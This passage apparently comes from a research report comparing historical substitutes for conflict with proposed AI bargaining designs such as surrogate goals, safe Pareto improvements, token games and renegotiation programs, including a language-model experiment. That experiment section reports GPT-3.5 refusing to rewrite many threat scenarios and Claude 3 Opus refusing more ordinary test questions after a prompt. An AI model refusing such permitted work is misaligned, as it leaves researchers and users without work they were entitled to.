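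Knowing the outcome also affects the scores. In 2016, when Myanmar's army had just let its opponents take office, an observer might reasonably have given it a 1 or even a 2 for accepting defeat, but the later coup makes the 0 look obvious. Loser's acceptance is the column most affected, because scoring it comes close to judging whether the substitute worked. Koch and colleagues reduced a similar problem by hiding each society's identity and political system from their coders, but nobody could disguise the duel of honour in this way.

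A substitute may also last because it handles only small disputes. When the prize is not worth fighting over, almost any procedure can settle the dispute. The International Court's record may be partly due to which cases states choose to bring. Darmangeat reports that mobile hunter-gatherers, particularly in Australia, rarely fought over resources, so some of the best-known agreed battles may have lasted partly because the winners gained no land.

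Comparing the same arrangement under different conditions avoids some of these problems. Iceland's laws were much the same for farmers and chieftains, but the courts could do little about disputes between chieftains of equal strength. Myanmar's army accepted electoral defeat in 2015 but rejected it five years later under the same constitution, after its prospects of winning a future election had worsened. The rules were roughly constant in both comparisons, so they are better evidence than the table that the loser's strength and prospects matter. However, other things changed over the same years, and there are still few cases.

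### Collapse and displacement

How long a substitute lasts is a poor measure of its stability if people abandon it for something better. The substitute at Thyrea collapsed because the two cities went back to the fight that the champions were meant to replace. Judicial combat did not collapse when English landholders chose juries instead, because their disputes stayed in court and the sheriff still carried out the result. Similarly, when a patient leaves a medical trial alive, researchers record that the patient survived at least that long rather than counting a death.

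Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100 units. A combat between champions would use up 5 units of each side's resources, and a coin toss would use up 2. At even odds, the combat is worth 45 to each side and the toss 48, so both sides will prefer the toss, provided that the same sheriff enforces either result. Strong enforcement can therefore lead the sides to abandon a particular form of contest sooner, because it also makes forms that use fewer resources binding, though contests of those forms may also become more frequent. If the combat instead gave one side a 60 percent chance of winning, it would be worth 55 to that side, which would refuse to switch to the toss.

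A harmful contest can persist because it suits the people in power, as the Tiwi spear duel suited the old men. According to Works in Progress, a Catholic missionary introduced fistfighting in the 1930s as a less violent alternative. An outsider could propose the change more easily than a young man who stood to gain from it.

The end of the European duel was also closer to displacement than to collapse, since gentlemen did not go back to killing each other in unregulated brawls. But a safer procedure alone would not have been enough to end dueling, because apologies and lawsuits had been available all along. Iceland is a mixed case because the old arrangement collapsed into fighting before the king's rule displaced it.

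Displacement can also address people's reasons for fighting. Glowacki finds that contact with states often sharply reduced raiding, partly because officials punished raiders and partly because young men found other ways to gain wealth and status. Some Bokondini in New Guinea took up preaching for the mission. Young Arbore men in Ethiopia sold guns and bullets to buy mobile phones.

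## How surrogate goals and token games work

Most of the human precedents developed gradually among people who were already fighting, whereas the proposals for AI agents are deliberate designs that still exist mainly on paper. Carrying out a threat can do great harm, but only the expectation of harm influences the bargaining. The designs therefore try to remove much of the harm while leaving each side's incentives unchanged.

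### Surrogate goals

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named them a year later. In Baumann's example, an agent that fears death threats makes itself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere, and nobody dies if the agent refuses to pay and the blackmailer carries out the threat.

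Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against him if he stays. Leaving would cost Bob $60 and earn Alice $60, the advertisements would cost Bob $200, and Bob's agent gives in with probability 0.7. Bob's expected loss is 0.7 × $60 + 0.3 × $200 = $102. Alice's expected gain is 0.7 × $60 − 0.3 × $100 = $12.

Now suppose the agent minds just as much when Alice burns $100, and gives in to a threat to burn it with the same probability. Bob's expected loss falls to 0.7 × 60 = 42, because a refusal no longer hurts him. Alice still expects to gain 12. She still wastes 30 on average, and Bob still loses the market seven times in ten, so the surrogate goal removes only the harm that the advertisements would have done.

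This depends on the agent responding equally to both threats. If it reasoned that burnt money does no harm and gave in only half the time, Alice would lose 20 on average by threatening to burn money, and she would go back to the advertisements. If it gave in 80 percent of the time, she would gain 28 and Bob would lose 48, so she would have more reason to make threats. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to be "threatener-neutral", meaning it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. A goal that made threats less rewarding might give threateners a reason to punish Bob for adopting it by targeting something he actually values.

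If Bob's agent responds identically to both threats, Alice is indifferent between them and might still choose the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his business. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes rewarding Alice instead, by letting a slightly cheaper surrogate threat work equally well. If burning $99 is as effective as spending $100 on advertisements, Alice gains 12.3 by burning money and 12 by advertising. She would want a larger discount if she doubted that the agent cared about burnt money.

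Baumann discusses several ways a surrogate goal could go wrong. An agent that hates platinum spheres might waste its principal's money preventing them, so he suggests choosing something that almost never occurs naturally, or making the agent care about it only when someone has made a threat. A blackmailer who wants a bigger threat might threaten both the sphere and the agent's life. This is less likely if the agent minds larger spheres more, because the blackmailer can raise the stakes with a larger sphere instead. Advances in mining could also make spheres so cheap that threats became more common. Burning money largely avoids this last problem, since burning $100 costs Alice as much as spending it.

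The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and rejected it, because an agent that truly cares about spheres has the same reason to deflect threats against them as it once had to deflect threats against its life. It might adopt another surrogate goal to protect the spheres, or delete its goal about spheres. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, but admits that it isn't clear how to build in this commitment.

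### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the goal of preventing people from burning money. They had GPT-4 write scenarios, corrected them by hand, and kept 101. In one, a fraudulent firm called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner named David pay for a listing in its directory. If he refuses, ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about him in the default-threat version, or burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate-threat version. Every scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

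The models only had to decide whether to give in. The researchers asked 20 times per scenario to estimate the probability that a model gave in to the default threat before it had a surrogate goal, and to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the difference between these two probabilities and averaged over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points.

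A small drop in how often Bob's agent gives in could change which threat Alice makes. If the agent gave in to the surrogate threat to burn money 67 percent of the time instead of 70, Alice's expected gain from it would fall from $12 to $7.20, and she would prefer the advertisement threat. She would then choose the surrogate threat only if carrying it out cost her about $85 or less.

The researchers first had to change how the models responded to ordinary threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made it trivial for them to respond the same way to different threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to default ones. So the researchers wrote a longer prompt that made the models' choices more varied and told them to resist pointless threats. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can copy its own response to a threat,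 and gives little evidence of whether that response was sensible.

They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to the matching default threats. The other two methods split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as a default threat, and then responded to the rewritten version. In one of these two methods, the researchers also fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting. Because the conversations are separate, the model generates its final response without the information that the original threat was harmless, so that information can't make it less likely to give in.

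Fine-tuning produced the most equal responses. The three-step method came close, and the simple prompt did far worse. The ranking was the same for every model, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step result covers only 55 scenarios.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. To test for these, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone threatening to burn it, for example in a bush fire. A model should treat these as it would without a surrogate goal. The three-step method changed the models' choices by between 1 and 5 percent. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 percent if the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 percent if it didn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9 percent. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, mostly because the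 model refused to answer more often, but it did not harm GPT-4's performance.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far behind the models that companies now use as agents. Newer models can probably recognise and rewrite a threat more reliably. The side effects may not shrink as much, since Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were about equally capable but reacted very differently to the same prompt.

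Nobody appears to have published a repeat with current models. The closest newer work is *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a guide to testing whether models make commitments that would later prevent them from using surrogate goals or similar designs. It sets out a method and next steps. DiGiovanni's research agenda reports anecdotally that current models mostly reason poorly about such designs, even after a long explanation.

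The experiment also had no real threatener, so it can't show whether someone like Alice would switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. This would also help when it isn't obvious what an equal response is. For example, if Bob's agent would answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, it has no clear equivalent response to burnt money.

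### Safe Pareto improvements

Bob doesn't need to know how often Alice will make threats or his agent will give in to see that the surrogate goal helps him. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), generalise this feature to games in which players send representatives to play for them. The players trust their representatives to play well but can't predict what they will do. A change to the representatives' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played.

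An SPI can therefore suit two parties who are each 75 percent sure of winning a fight over a prize worth 100, even though no lottery would satisfy both. Suppose they could replace the fight with something that always produces the same winner but does each side 2 units of damage instead of 20. Each side would then expect 73 instead of 55 by its own estimate. At least one of them is wrong about the odds, but both are better off by 18 whatever the true odds are.

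Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the idea with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country can raise an army or send only its leader, and either way it can demand the desert or hold back. If both raise armies and both demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The payoffs are the same when neither country has an army, except that if both leaders demand the desert, they only quarrel and each country gets 1. But a country without an army gets −5 if the other has one, so both raise armies.

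In the SPI, both countries tell their representatives to raise no army and to treat a quarrel between the leaders as if it were worth −3. The representatives then face the same choice, with the same payoffs, as they did with armies, so they should demand the desert exactly as often. But when both demand it, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. If each representative demands the desert one time in four, for example, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that they will be no worse off without knowing how often their representatives will demand the desert. This matters because *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes the question of which stable outcome players will reach as "unsolved and probably unsolvable".

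The argument assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and having such actions available doesn't affect how they play. Second, once no player has a strictly dominated action left, they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by renaming actions and, for each player, multiplying the payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

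Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge limits to both assumptions. Dominated actions can matter if the representatives can make further commitments or will play the game repeatedly. Isomorphic games can also differ in ways the payoffs don't capture. Armies settled on "no gas" because that limit was obvious, and a commission may feel differently about sending a leader than about sending an army, regardless of its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that anything relevant to the decision belongs in the description of the game, so two games with different contexts may not count as isomorphic. This keeps their mathematical results valid but leaves open how many real disputes those results cover.

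The arrangement must also prevent either country from profiting by keeping its army while the other gives one up. Each country therefore publishes instructions that tell its representative to follow the SPI if the other country's instructions match, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. A country that refuses to take part can then get at most 0, which it does by holding back. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can support any SPI this way if the original game would give each of them at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The proof assumes that the representatives can't depart from their published instructions.

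Some SPIs require only one side to change its instructions, as with Bob's surrogate goal. In another example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots share a resource. One steals as much as it can, so the other guards the resource closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal and tell it to value each honest outcome as it would have valued the matching outcome with theft and guarding. The other robot then has no reason to stand guard, and both owners gain.

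An owner with such power to commit could seemingly do better by insisting on its preferred outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side might resist this out of fairness, or to keep a reputation for standing up to pressure. The other side has no such reason to resist a change that also helps it.

### Token games

Changing a representative's payoffs works only if others can tell which payoffs it is using. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes token games, which don't require anyone to change what they want. The players first promise to take particular actions in the real dispute for each combination of moves in the token game. They then secretly write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. The moves have no effect apart from these promises. Others can see afterwards whether the players kept their promises, so a court or a concern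 for reputation could enforce them.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper applies this to a version of Chicken. Both players can dare or swerve, and Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never concede by default, because swerving always gives it more. The table lists the remaining outcomes, with Player 1's move and payoff first.

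| Moves | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the players do after announcing these moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays it 4 |

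Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the token game is isomorphic to the original one, and a player who would have dared should announce Dare. Neither player does worse in any row. A player sure of winning gets 5 in both games, so it loses nothing by agreeing to the token game, whereas agreeing to a fair coin toss would lower its expected payoff.

The gains come from Player 2's concession, which is worth 8 in total, while no other outcome is worth more than 6. The players could not use the concession before because Player 2 would have got nothing.

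When both players announce Dare, they must still sometimes crash. If they always swerved, each would get 3, the same as a player gets by announcing Swerve against Dare. Announcing Dare would then never be worse than announcing Swerve, and the game would no longer be Chicken.

Without the option to concede, payments between the players can't improve this game, because every outcome except the crash is already worth 6 in total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if they both announce Dare and nothing otherwise. If both announce Dare, they choose a peaceful outcome worth 6 instead of crashing and pay the outsider 24. This leaves them with −18 between them, the same as if they had crashed. A buyer who thinks each player will dare one time in six expects to receive 24/36, or about 0.67, and might pay nearly that much. The players divide the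 price and keep it whatever happens.

The contract works rather like a bond, since the players lose money instead of fighting. They must be able to pay the 24, and the buyer must be unable to influence their moves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest hiding the price from the players until the game is over, so that they can't infer from it what the buyer expects them to do.

To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games with between three and nine actions per player. Giving representatives new payoffs produced an SPI in 6 percent of the games, token games without payments in 9 percent, and token games with payments in 46 percent. In most of that 46 percent, only one player could gain. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the designs than for predicting how often any of them would help.

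A game can also have more than one SPI, and the players may disagree about which to use. In the example with the table, they could instead add 1 to every payoff. A player who expects to win by daring would prefer this because it would get 6 instead of 5, but one who worries about a crash would prefer the version in the table, where each player gets −2 instead of −8 if both dare. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. If the players can't agree, they are left with the original game.

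### Simulated conflict and renegotiation

DiGiovanni's agenda describes simulated conflict, in which AI agents bargain as they otherwise would but, if they fail to agree, simulate a war instead of fighting one. In the running example, suppose A would win a fight four times in five, and a simulation reduces each side's payoff by 2. A then expects 78 from the simulation and 60 from fighting, while B expects 18 from the simulation and 0 from fighting.

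An accurate simulation, unlike a fair coin toss, therefore satisfies the participation condition even when one side is much stronger. Whether it also satisfies the compliance condition depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the sides didn't know which of them was stronger, the loser may learn from the simulation that it would lose a real war too, as stags do from a shoving match. But if both already knew that A was stronger and A lost the simulation by bad luck, A would still gain by fighting, and only sanctions or a binding commitment could stop it.

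Simulated conflict is one form of renegotiation. DiGiovanni describes a renegotiation program as making the same demand as its owner's original strategy. If the demands clash and the other side also uses such a program, each program proposes a less harmful way to end the dispute, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Otherwise the original conflict goes ahead.

In DiGiovanni's example, two agents, A and B, bargain over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands a 50 percent share. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The renegotiation programs still demand 50 and 80 percent, so bargaining still fails. Both programs then propose that each side try to seize control without using any doomsday device, so the agents still fight, but with far less at risk.

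DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) prove in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use renegotiation. Under similar conditions, each will accept at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In Chicken without the option to concede, that payoff is 1, so two players who both dare could each get at least 1 instead of −9. Each can offer a set of acceptable outcomes, so they don't have to guess the same proposal.

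With such a fallback, daring is never worse than swerving, so a player may be tempted to dare more often. The proofs therefore need assumptions about how each side expects the other to respond to an offer to renegotiate.

### The nearest human precedents

DiGiovanni names two precedents for SPIs in general, and counting coup seems closer to surrogate goals than the other. Plains Indian warriors gave great weight to a touch that did no harm, much as Bob's agent takes burnt money as seriously as hostile advertisements. Baumann mentions a similar case, anger over burnt flags, but the people whose flag is burnt share that anger, while Bob doesn't care about Alice's money.

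The other, single combat, resembles simulated conflict because a small fight stands in for a large one. Red deer displays resemble it more closely because, unlike single combat, they test much of what would decide a more dangerous fight.

Token games most resemble trial by battle in England, where the champions' fight mattered only because the court had promised to give the land to the winning side. The word "Dare" on a piece of paper likewise matters only because the players have promised to act on it. A token game stays closer to the original dispute than trial by battle did, because the players still choose between daring and swerving and face the same incentives.

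The closest precedent for renegotiation may be Germany and Britain's restraint in not using gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. They had already failed to settle their dispute and were at war, but each held back gas as long as the other did. They didn't have to agree on who deserved to win, just as A and B don't have to agree on a fair share before giving up the doomsday device. But Britain was ready to use gas first if German troops landed, which a binding renegotiation program would have prevented.

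## Whether a cheaper conflict leads to harder bargaining

If failed bargaining does less harm, each side has less reason to avoid it. Economists call this moral hazard. A driver whose insurer will pay for any damage, for example, has less reason to drive carefully. Surrogate goals and similar designs could make the sides bargain so much harder that one side would refuse to use the design.

Once Bob adopts the surrogate goal, giving in to Alice still costs him $60, but refusing no longer costs him the $200 of damage from her advertisements. He would then like his agent to refuse more often. If it gave in with probability 0.2 instead of 0.7, and Alice kept threatening to burn money, his expected loss would fall from $42 to $12.

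Alice can foresee this. If Bob's agent gives in with probability 0.2, she expects to lose $68 by threatening to burn money (0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 100 = −68) and to gain $12 by threatening Bob's business. So she ignores the surrogate goal and threatens his business, and his expected loss goes back up to $102. Bob does even worse if his agent has become less likely to give in to any threat and Alice hasn't noticed. She then runs the advertisements four times in five, and his expected loss is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 200 = $172.

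Harder bargaining doesn't always mean that a substitute leaves the parties worse off. In the running example, each side loses 20 in a fight and 2 in a coin toss. If the two sides would otherwise fight over one dispute in ten, they lose no more by tossing a coin over every dispute. The danger is that a party becomes tougher and then meets an opponent who won't use the substitute, or that a small conflict grows into a large one.

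### Small wars between nuclear states

Governments with nuclear weapons may have faced a similar temptation. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that when neither side dares to start a nuclear war, both may feel safer starting a smaller one, an idea known as the stability–instability paradox. It helps to show whether people start more conflicts when they expect them to be less destructive, although the smaller war isn't a conflict substitute, because nobody agreed that it would settle anything. Robert Jervis, who helped to develop the idea, doubted that the effect was strong, because a government that starts a small war can't be sure of keeping it small.

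Statistical studies of how nuclear weapons affect conflict have reached different results. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that two nuclear-armed states are far less likely to go to war with each other but take more risks in minor disputes. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) found neither effect. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, but that figure was due in large part to a computational error.

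Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. They think this is because states want more once they have nuclear weapons, not because the bomb protects them while they attack stronger neighbours. But *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, a reanalysis of their data, concludes that the emboldening effect is less robust than they claimed.

Both studies compare nuclear pairs with pairs of states from all over the world. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) objects that Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about, can't show how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons. In its own data, nuclear pairs account for only 1,115 of 566,221 yearly observations, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict.

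Bailo and Goldsmith instead built an artificial comparison for each of three pairs of rivals. They weighted other pairs of states so that their combined record of conflict was similar to the rivals' own record before both rivals had nuclear weapons. The comparison for India and Pakistan is 57 percent Egypt-Israel and 32 percent Greece-Turkey.

Conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above the artificial comparison after 1990, which they count as the year Pakistan became a nuclear power. China and India showed no such rise after 1988. North Korea and the United States had less conflict than predicted after 2006, though the data cover only four of those years. The paradox therefore fits one of the three cases, and scholars have studied that case so often partly because it seems to fit.

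Even the case of India and Pakistan may not support the objection. Bailo and Goldsmith draw on Robert Powell's 2015 model of nuclear crises, in which using more force improves a state's chance of winning but makes nuclear war more likely. India has the stronger army, but Pakistan cares more about Kashmir. India holds back because a large attack might lead to nuclear war, so Pakistan can risk small attacks. In this account, Pakistan is bold because escalation is a real danger. Snyder instead expected states to be bold because escalation was unlikely, and only his explanation resembles the objection to surrogate goals.

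The historical record doesn't settle which explanation is right. In the Kargil war of 1999, Indian forces did not cross the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India's army chief at the time said this was mainly to win international support, while the political scientist Sumit Ganguly thinks India feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists further crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. India used increasing force in the last three, but none became a full-scale war.

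In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict, in which states act against each other through others. They find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. This fits the idea that rivals shift to whatever form of conflict seems least likely to escalate. But nuclear states also tend to have distant interests and the money to sponsor other people's wars, so their weapons may not be the main reason.

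A government with nuclear weapons usually hasn't promised to be as cautious about small wars as it would have been without the weapons, but Bob's surrogate goal depends on a similar promise.

### Bandits with toy guns

The researcher Vojta Kovařík uses an example to show how hard that promise may be to keep. A merchant sends caravans through a forest full of bandits. Each caravan carries goods worth $10, and each side spends $1 on food. If the bandits attack with real guns and the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods get trampled, the two sides split the rest, and each ends up with $3. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures people on both sides, and each side ends up at −$2. Caravans that expect an attack therefore give in.

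Now suppose the caravans promise to respond to toy guns exactly as they respond to real ones. Bandits can then switch to toy guns, nothing gets trampled, and a caravan that gives in keeps $4. But a caravan that resists a toy gun keeps $9. If a share ε of bandits still carry real guns, resisting earns the merchant

9(1 − ε) − 2ε

on average, while giving in earns 4(1 − ε) + 3ε. Resisting is better once more than half of the bandits carry toys. If nine in ten do, it earns $7.90 instead of $3.90.

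The merchant can order the caravans to resist both kinds of gun without breaking the promise, since the caravans still respond to both in the same way. Bandits who can visibly commit first will therefore keep their real guns, because committing to them forces the caravans to give in.

Few people would mind if tougher caravans drove the bandits into farming, but Kovařík also considers useful neighbours, such as rangers who keep monsters out of the forest. If the caravans become too tough for the rangers to make a living, the rangers leave and the merchant has to stop trading. The merchant then gets $0 and the rangers $1, though each could have had $3.

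Kovařík thinks the toy guns would work fully as intended only if they came as a surprise. He imagines that after the caravan has set out, a fairy nobody has heard of appears and offers both sides a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with milder ones. By then, the merchant can't change the caravan's orders.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that the merchant can promise more than equal treatment. The merchant should work out what the caravans would do if only real guns existed, and commit them to doing the same when they face toys. Bandits should switch to toys only for caravans whose merchant has made this promise. Kovařík agrees that such a promise would work but says he has no idea how people could make it. If toy guns have been common for years, it's hard to say how a merchant would have behaved in a world without them.

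He also thinks competition could make caravans tougher even if no merchant meant to break a promise. Merchants whose caravans happen to resist more often would earn more and expand, others would copy them, and merchants who held back would lose business. Shah answers that a caravan known for keeping the stronger promise would face toy guns while its rivals faced real ones, so it could outcompete them. This works only if bandits can tell that a caravan resists no more often than it would have if nobody had invented toy guns. Kovařík doubts they could, at least while people choose the caravans, though he finds the stronger promise more realistic for a very powerful AI.

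### Paying lawyers to mind

Caspar Oesterheld thinks the problem is manageable in some settings. In his example, two people send lawyers to settle a dispute. They have signed a contract that pays each lawyer according to the result of the substitute game and forbids any other payment. The lawyers may know that their clients don't mind being shot with a water gun, and a client may even beg the lawyer never to give in. But the lawyer earns more by giving the water gun the weight it has in the contract, and so has a reason to ignore the client.

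A client can still choose the lawyer, and Oesterheld admits that someone who hires one for a single dispute might pick a more aggressive lawyer because of the contract. But he expects that people would often hire their usual lawyer and would find it hard to judge how aggressive other lawyers are. Kovařík suspects that people are better at judging this than they realise.

A company could choose an AI agent more precisely by first testing many in practice negotiations. A before-and-after comparison like the one Oesterheld and colleagues ran on language models would assure Alice that Bob hadn't made his agent tougher after giving it the surrogate goal, but not that he would have chosen the same agent if surrogate goals didn't exist.

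### Participation and foreknowledge independence

The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two promises that an agent might have to keep before others will accept a safe Pareto improvement. Under *participation independence*, the agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the counterpart wouldn't take part.

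Suppose an agent demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that the counterpart would refuse. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. It might demand the extra 10 percent because it expects the arrangement to make any conflict milder.

Kovařík's merchant does much the same by ordering the caravans to resist both kinds of gun, though he would have ordered them to give in if he had expected only real guns. Shah's stronger promise is close to foreknowledge independence.

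Participation independence removes the counterpart's reason to refuse the arrangement. The counterpart faces a demand for 60 percent whether or not it takes part, so refusing wins no concession and exposes it to a worse conflict if bargaining fails. But both sides can still be worse off than if nobody had invented the arrangement. If the counterpart insists on half and won't take part, the two may fight a real war that a demand for 50 percent would have avoided.

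Foreknowledge independence would prevent this but is probably harder to achieve. An agent can satisfy participation independence by ignoring whether its counterpart takes part. To satisfy foreknowledge independence, its developers may also have to ignore their own expectations while they build it. Oesterheld warns that this could fail if he planned to hand his resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years and, because of that plan, made many decisions differently in the meantime. The Center leaves open whether agents need foreknowledge independence and says the argument for it is less clear.

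The order of Bob's decisions may also matter. If he gives his agent the surrogate goal first and then lets it decide how to respond to threats, the agent cares about burnt money and so has a reason to be careful. But if he first decides how often the agent will give in, knowing that Alice will only burn her own money, he has a reason to make it tougher.

### What renegotiation can guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues study when a player would choose to take part. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. A renegotiation program contains a default, which is the program its owner would otherwise have used.

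A player appears to lose nothing by renegotiating, because both programs act on their defaults if the proposals don't match, and neither player does worse if they do. But an opponent could still treat a player worse merely for being willing to renegotiate. The proof therefore assumes players are certain that an opponent that doesn't end up renegotiating will respond to the new program as it would have responded to the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because the new program treats such an opponent as the default would. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

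This doesn't help two players who propose different improvements. In one of their examples, two people's AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, the second is worth 1 to Player 1 and 3 to Player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. Each assistant might insist on its own player's favourite slot.

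The least that either player gets in any efficient outcome is 1. Each program can therefore add to its list of acceptable outcomes those that give the other player exactly 1 and its own player at least 1. Both lists then include the third slot, so the meeting takes place. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players lose nothing by extending their lists this way, and that if both do so, each gets at least 1.

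The payoffs in the extra outcomes are deliberately low enough that Player 2 can't gain by refusing Player 1's favourite slot and forcing bargaining to fail. Player 2 gets 1 if bargaining fails, the same as it would get by accepting that slot.

This second proof assumes that the other side won't become less willing to compromise in response to the longer list. Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw, which the Center's agenda acknowledges: the algorithm offers its fallback to any opponent with a similar program, however hard that opponent bargains during renegotiation.

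Suppose Player 2 can propose a coin toss between the first two slots, worth 2 to each player, and is sure that Player 1 will accept. It can also hold out for the second slot, which is worth 3 to it and which it thinks Player 1 will accept with probability 0.6. Without a fallback, holding out is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so Player 2 proposes the toss. With a guaranteed payoff of 1 if they fail to agree, holding out is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so Player 2 holds out. Player 1 then gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have expected from the toss.

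The obvious fix is to offer the fallback only to opponents who don't respond to it by bargaining harder. An opponent who bargained harder would then lose the fallback that made doing so attractive. The Center expects this to work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

The agenda also considers agents that judge one another by crude signs, such as whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all. They might do this because they fear being exploited if they respond to more detailed information. An agent that refuses safe Pareto improvements could then bargain harder against everyone who accepts them, so mere willingness to take part would be a disadvantage.

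Even with the repair, the guarantee mainly removes very bad outcomes. When two sides can divide a prize of 100, the worst efficient outcome for either is to get 0. If each side has an even chance of winning a fight but loses 60 from fighting, win or lose, the fight is worth −10 to each, and the guarantee raises this to 0. If each side loses only 20 from fighting, the fight is already worth 30, and the guarantee adds nothing.

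The proofs also take each player's default program as given. They compare a program that demands 60 percent with one that makes the same demand but allows renegotiation. They don't show that the second program's owner would have demanded 60 percent if renegotiation had been impossible, so even programs that satisfy participation independence can violate foreknowledge independence.

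## What carries over to AI agents and what does not

A surrogate goal or a token game can fail even if nobody bargains harder because of it. Like a duel or an election, it needs rules that both sides understand and a reason for the loser to accept the result. AI agents can meet some of these requirements more easily than people can, but designers who copy the human cases too closely may solve the wrong problem.

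### Knowing the rules and choosing the same ones

A duel requires both men to know about it, but a surrogate goal can help Bob even if only some of the people who might threaten him know about it. If Alice has never heard that Bob's agent cares about burnt money, she threatens his business as before, the agent responds as before, and Bob's expected loss stays at $102. If half the people who might threaten him know about the goal, his average loss falls to $72.

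Bob loses some of this safety if he makes his agent less willing to give in to threats against his business, hoping to steer Alice towards the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this the main drawback of changing how an agent responds to default threats. If the agent gives in 65 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal costs Bob $109 on average.

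Misunderstandings matter more when both sides have to change their instructions. In the example of the two countries and the desert, each country's instructions take effect only if the other's match, so a difference in wording could send both armies to war. Language models might avoid this by judging whether the instructions mean the same thing. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players submitted strategies in ordinary English. One player at a time could split 60 units with another or keep them all. A language model read both players' strategies and applied the deciding player's. The best of nine strategies was to share with anyone who would share in return.

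When two players use that strategy, however, the text allows them to both share or both take everything, because each should do whatever the other will do. The language model chose sharing, though the text doesn't require it. A cooperative player whose text is misread as exploitative also loses a lot, because receiving a share is worth about five times what a player gives up by sharing.

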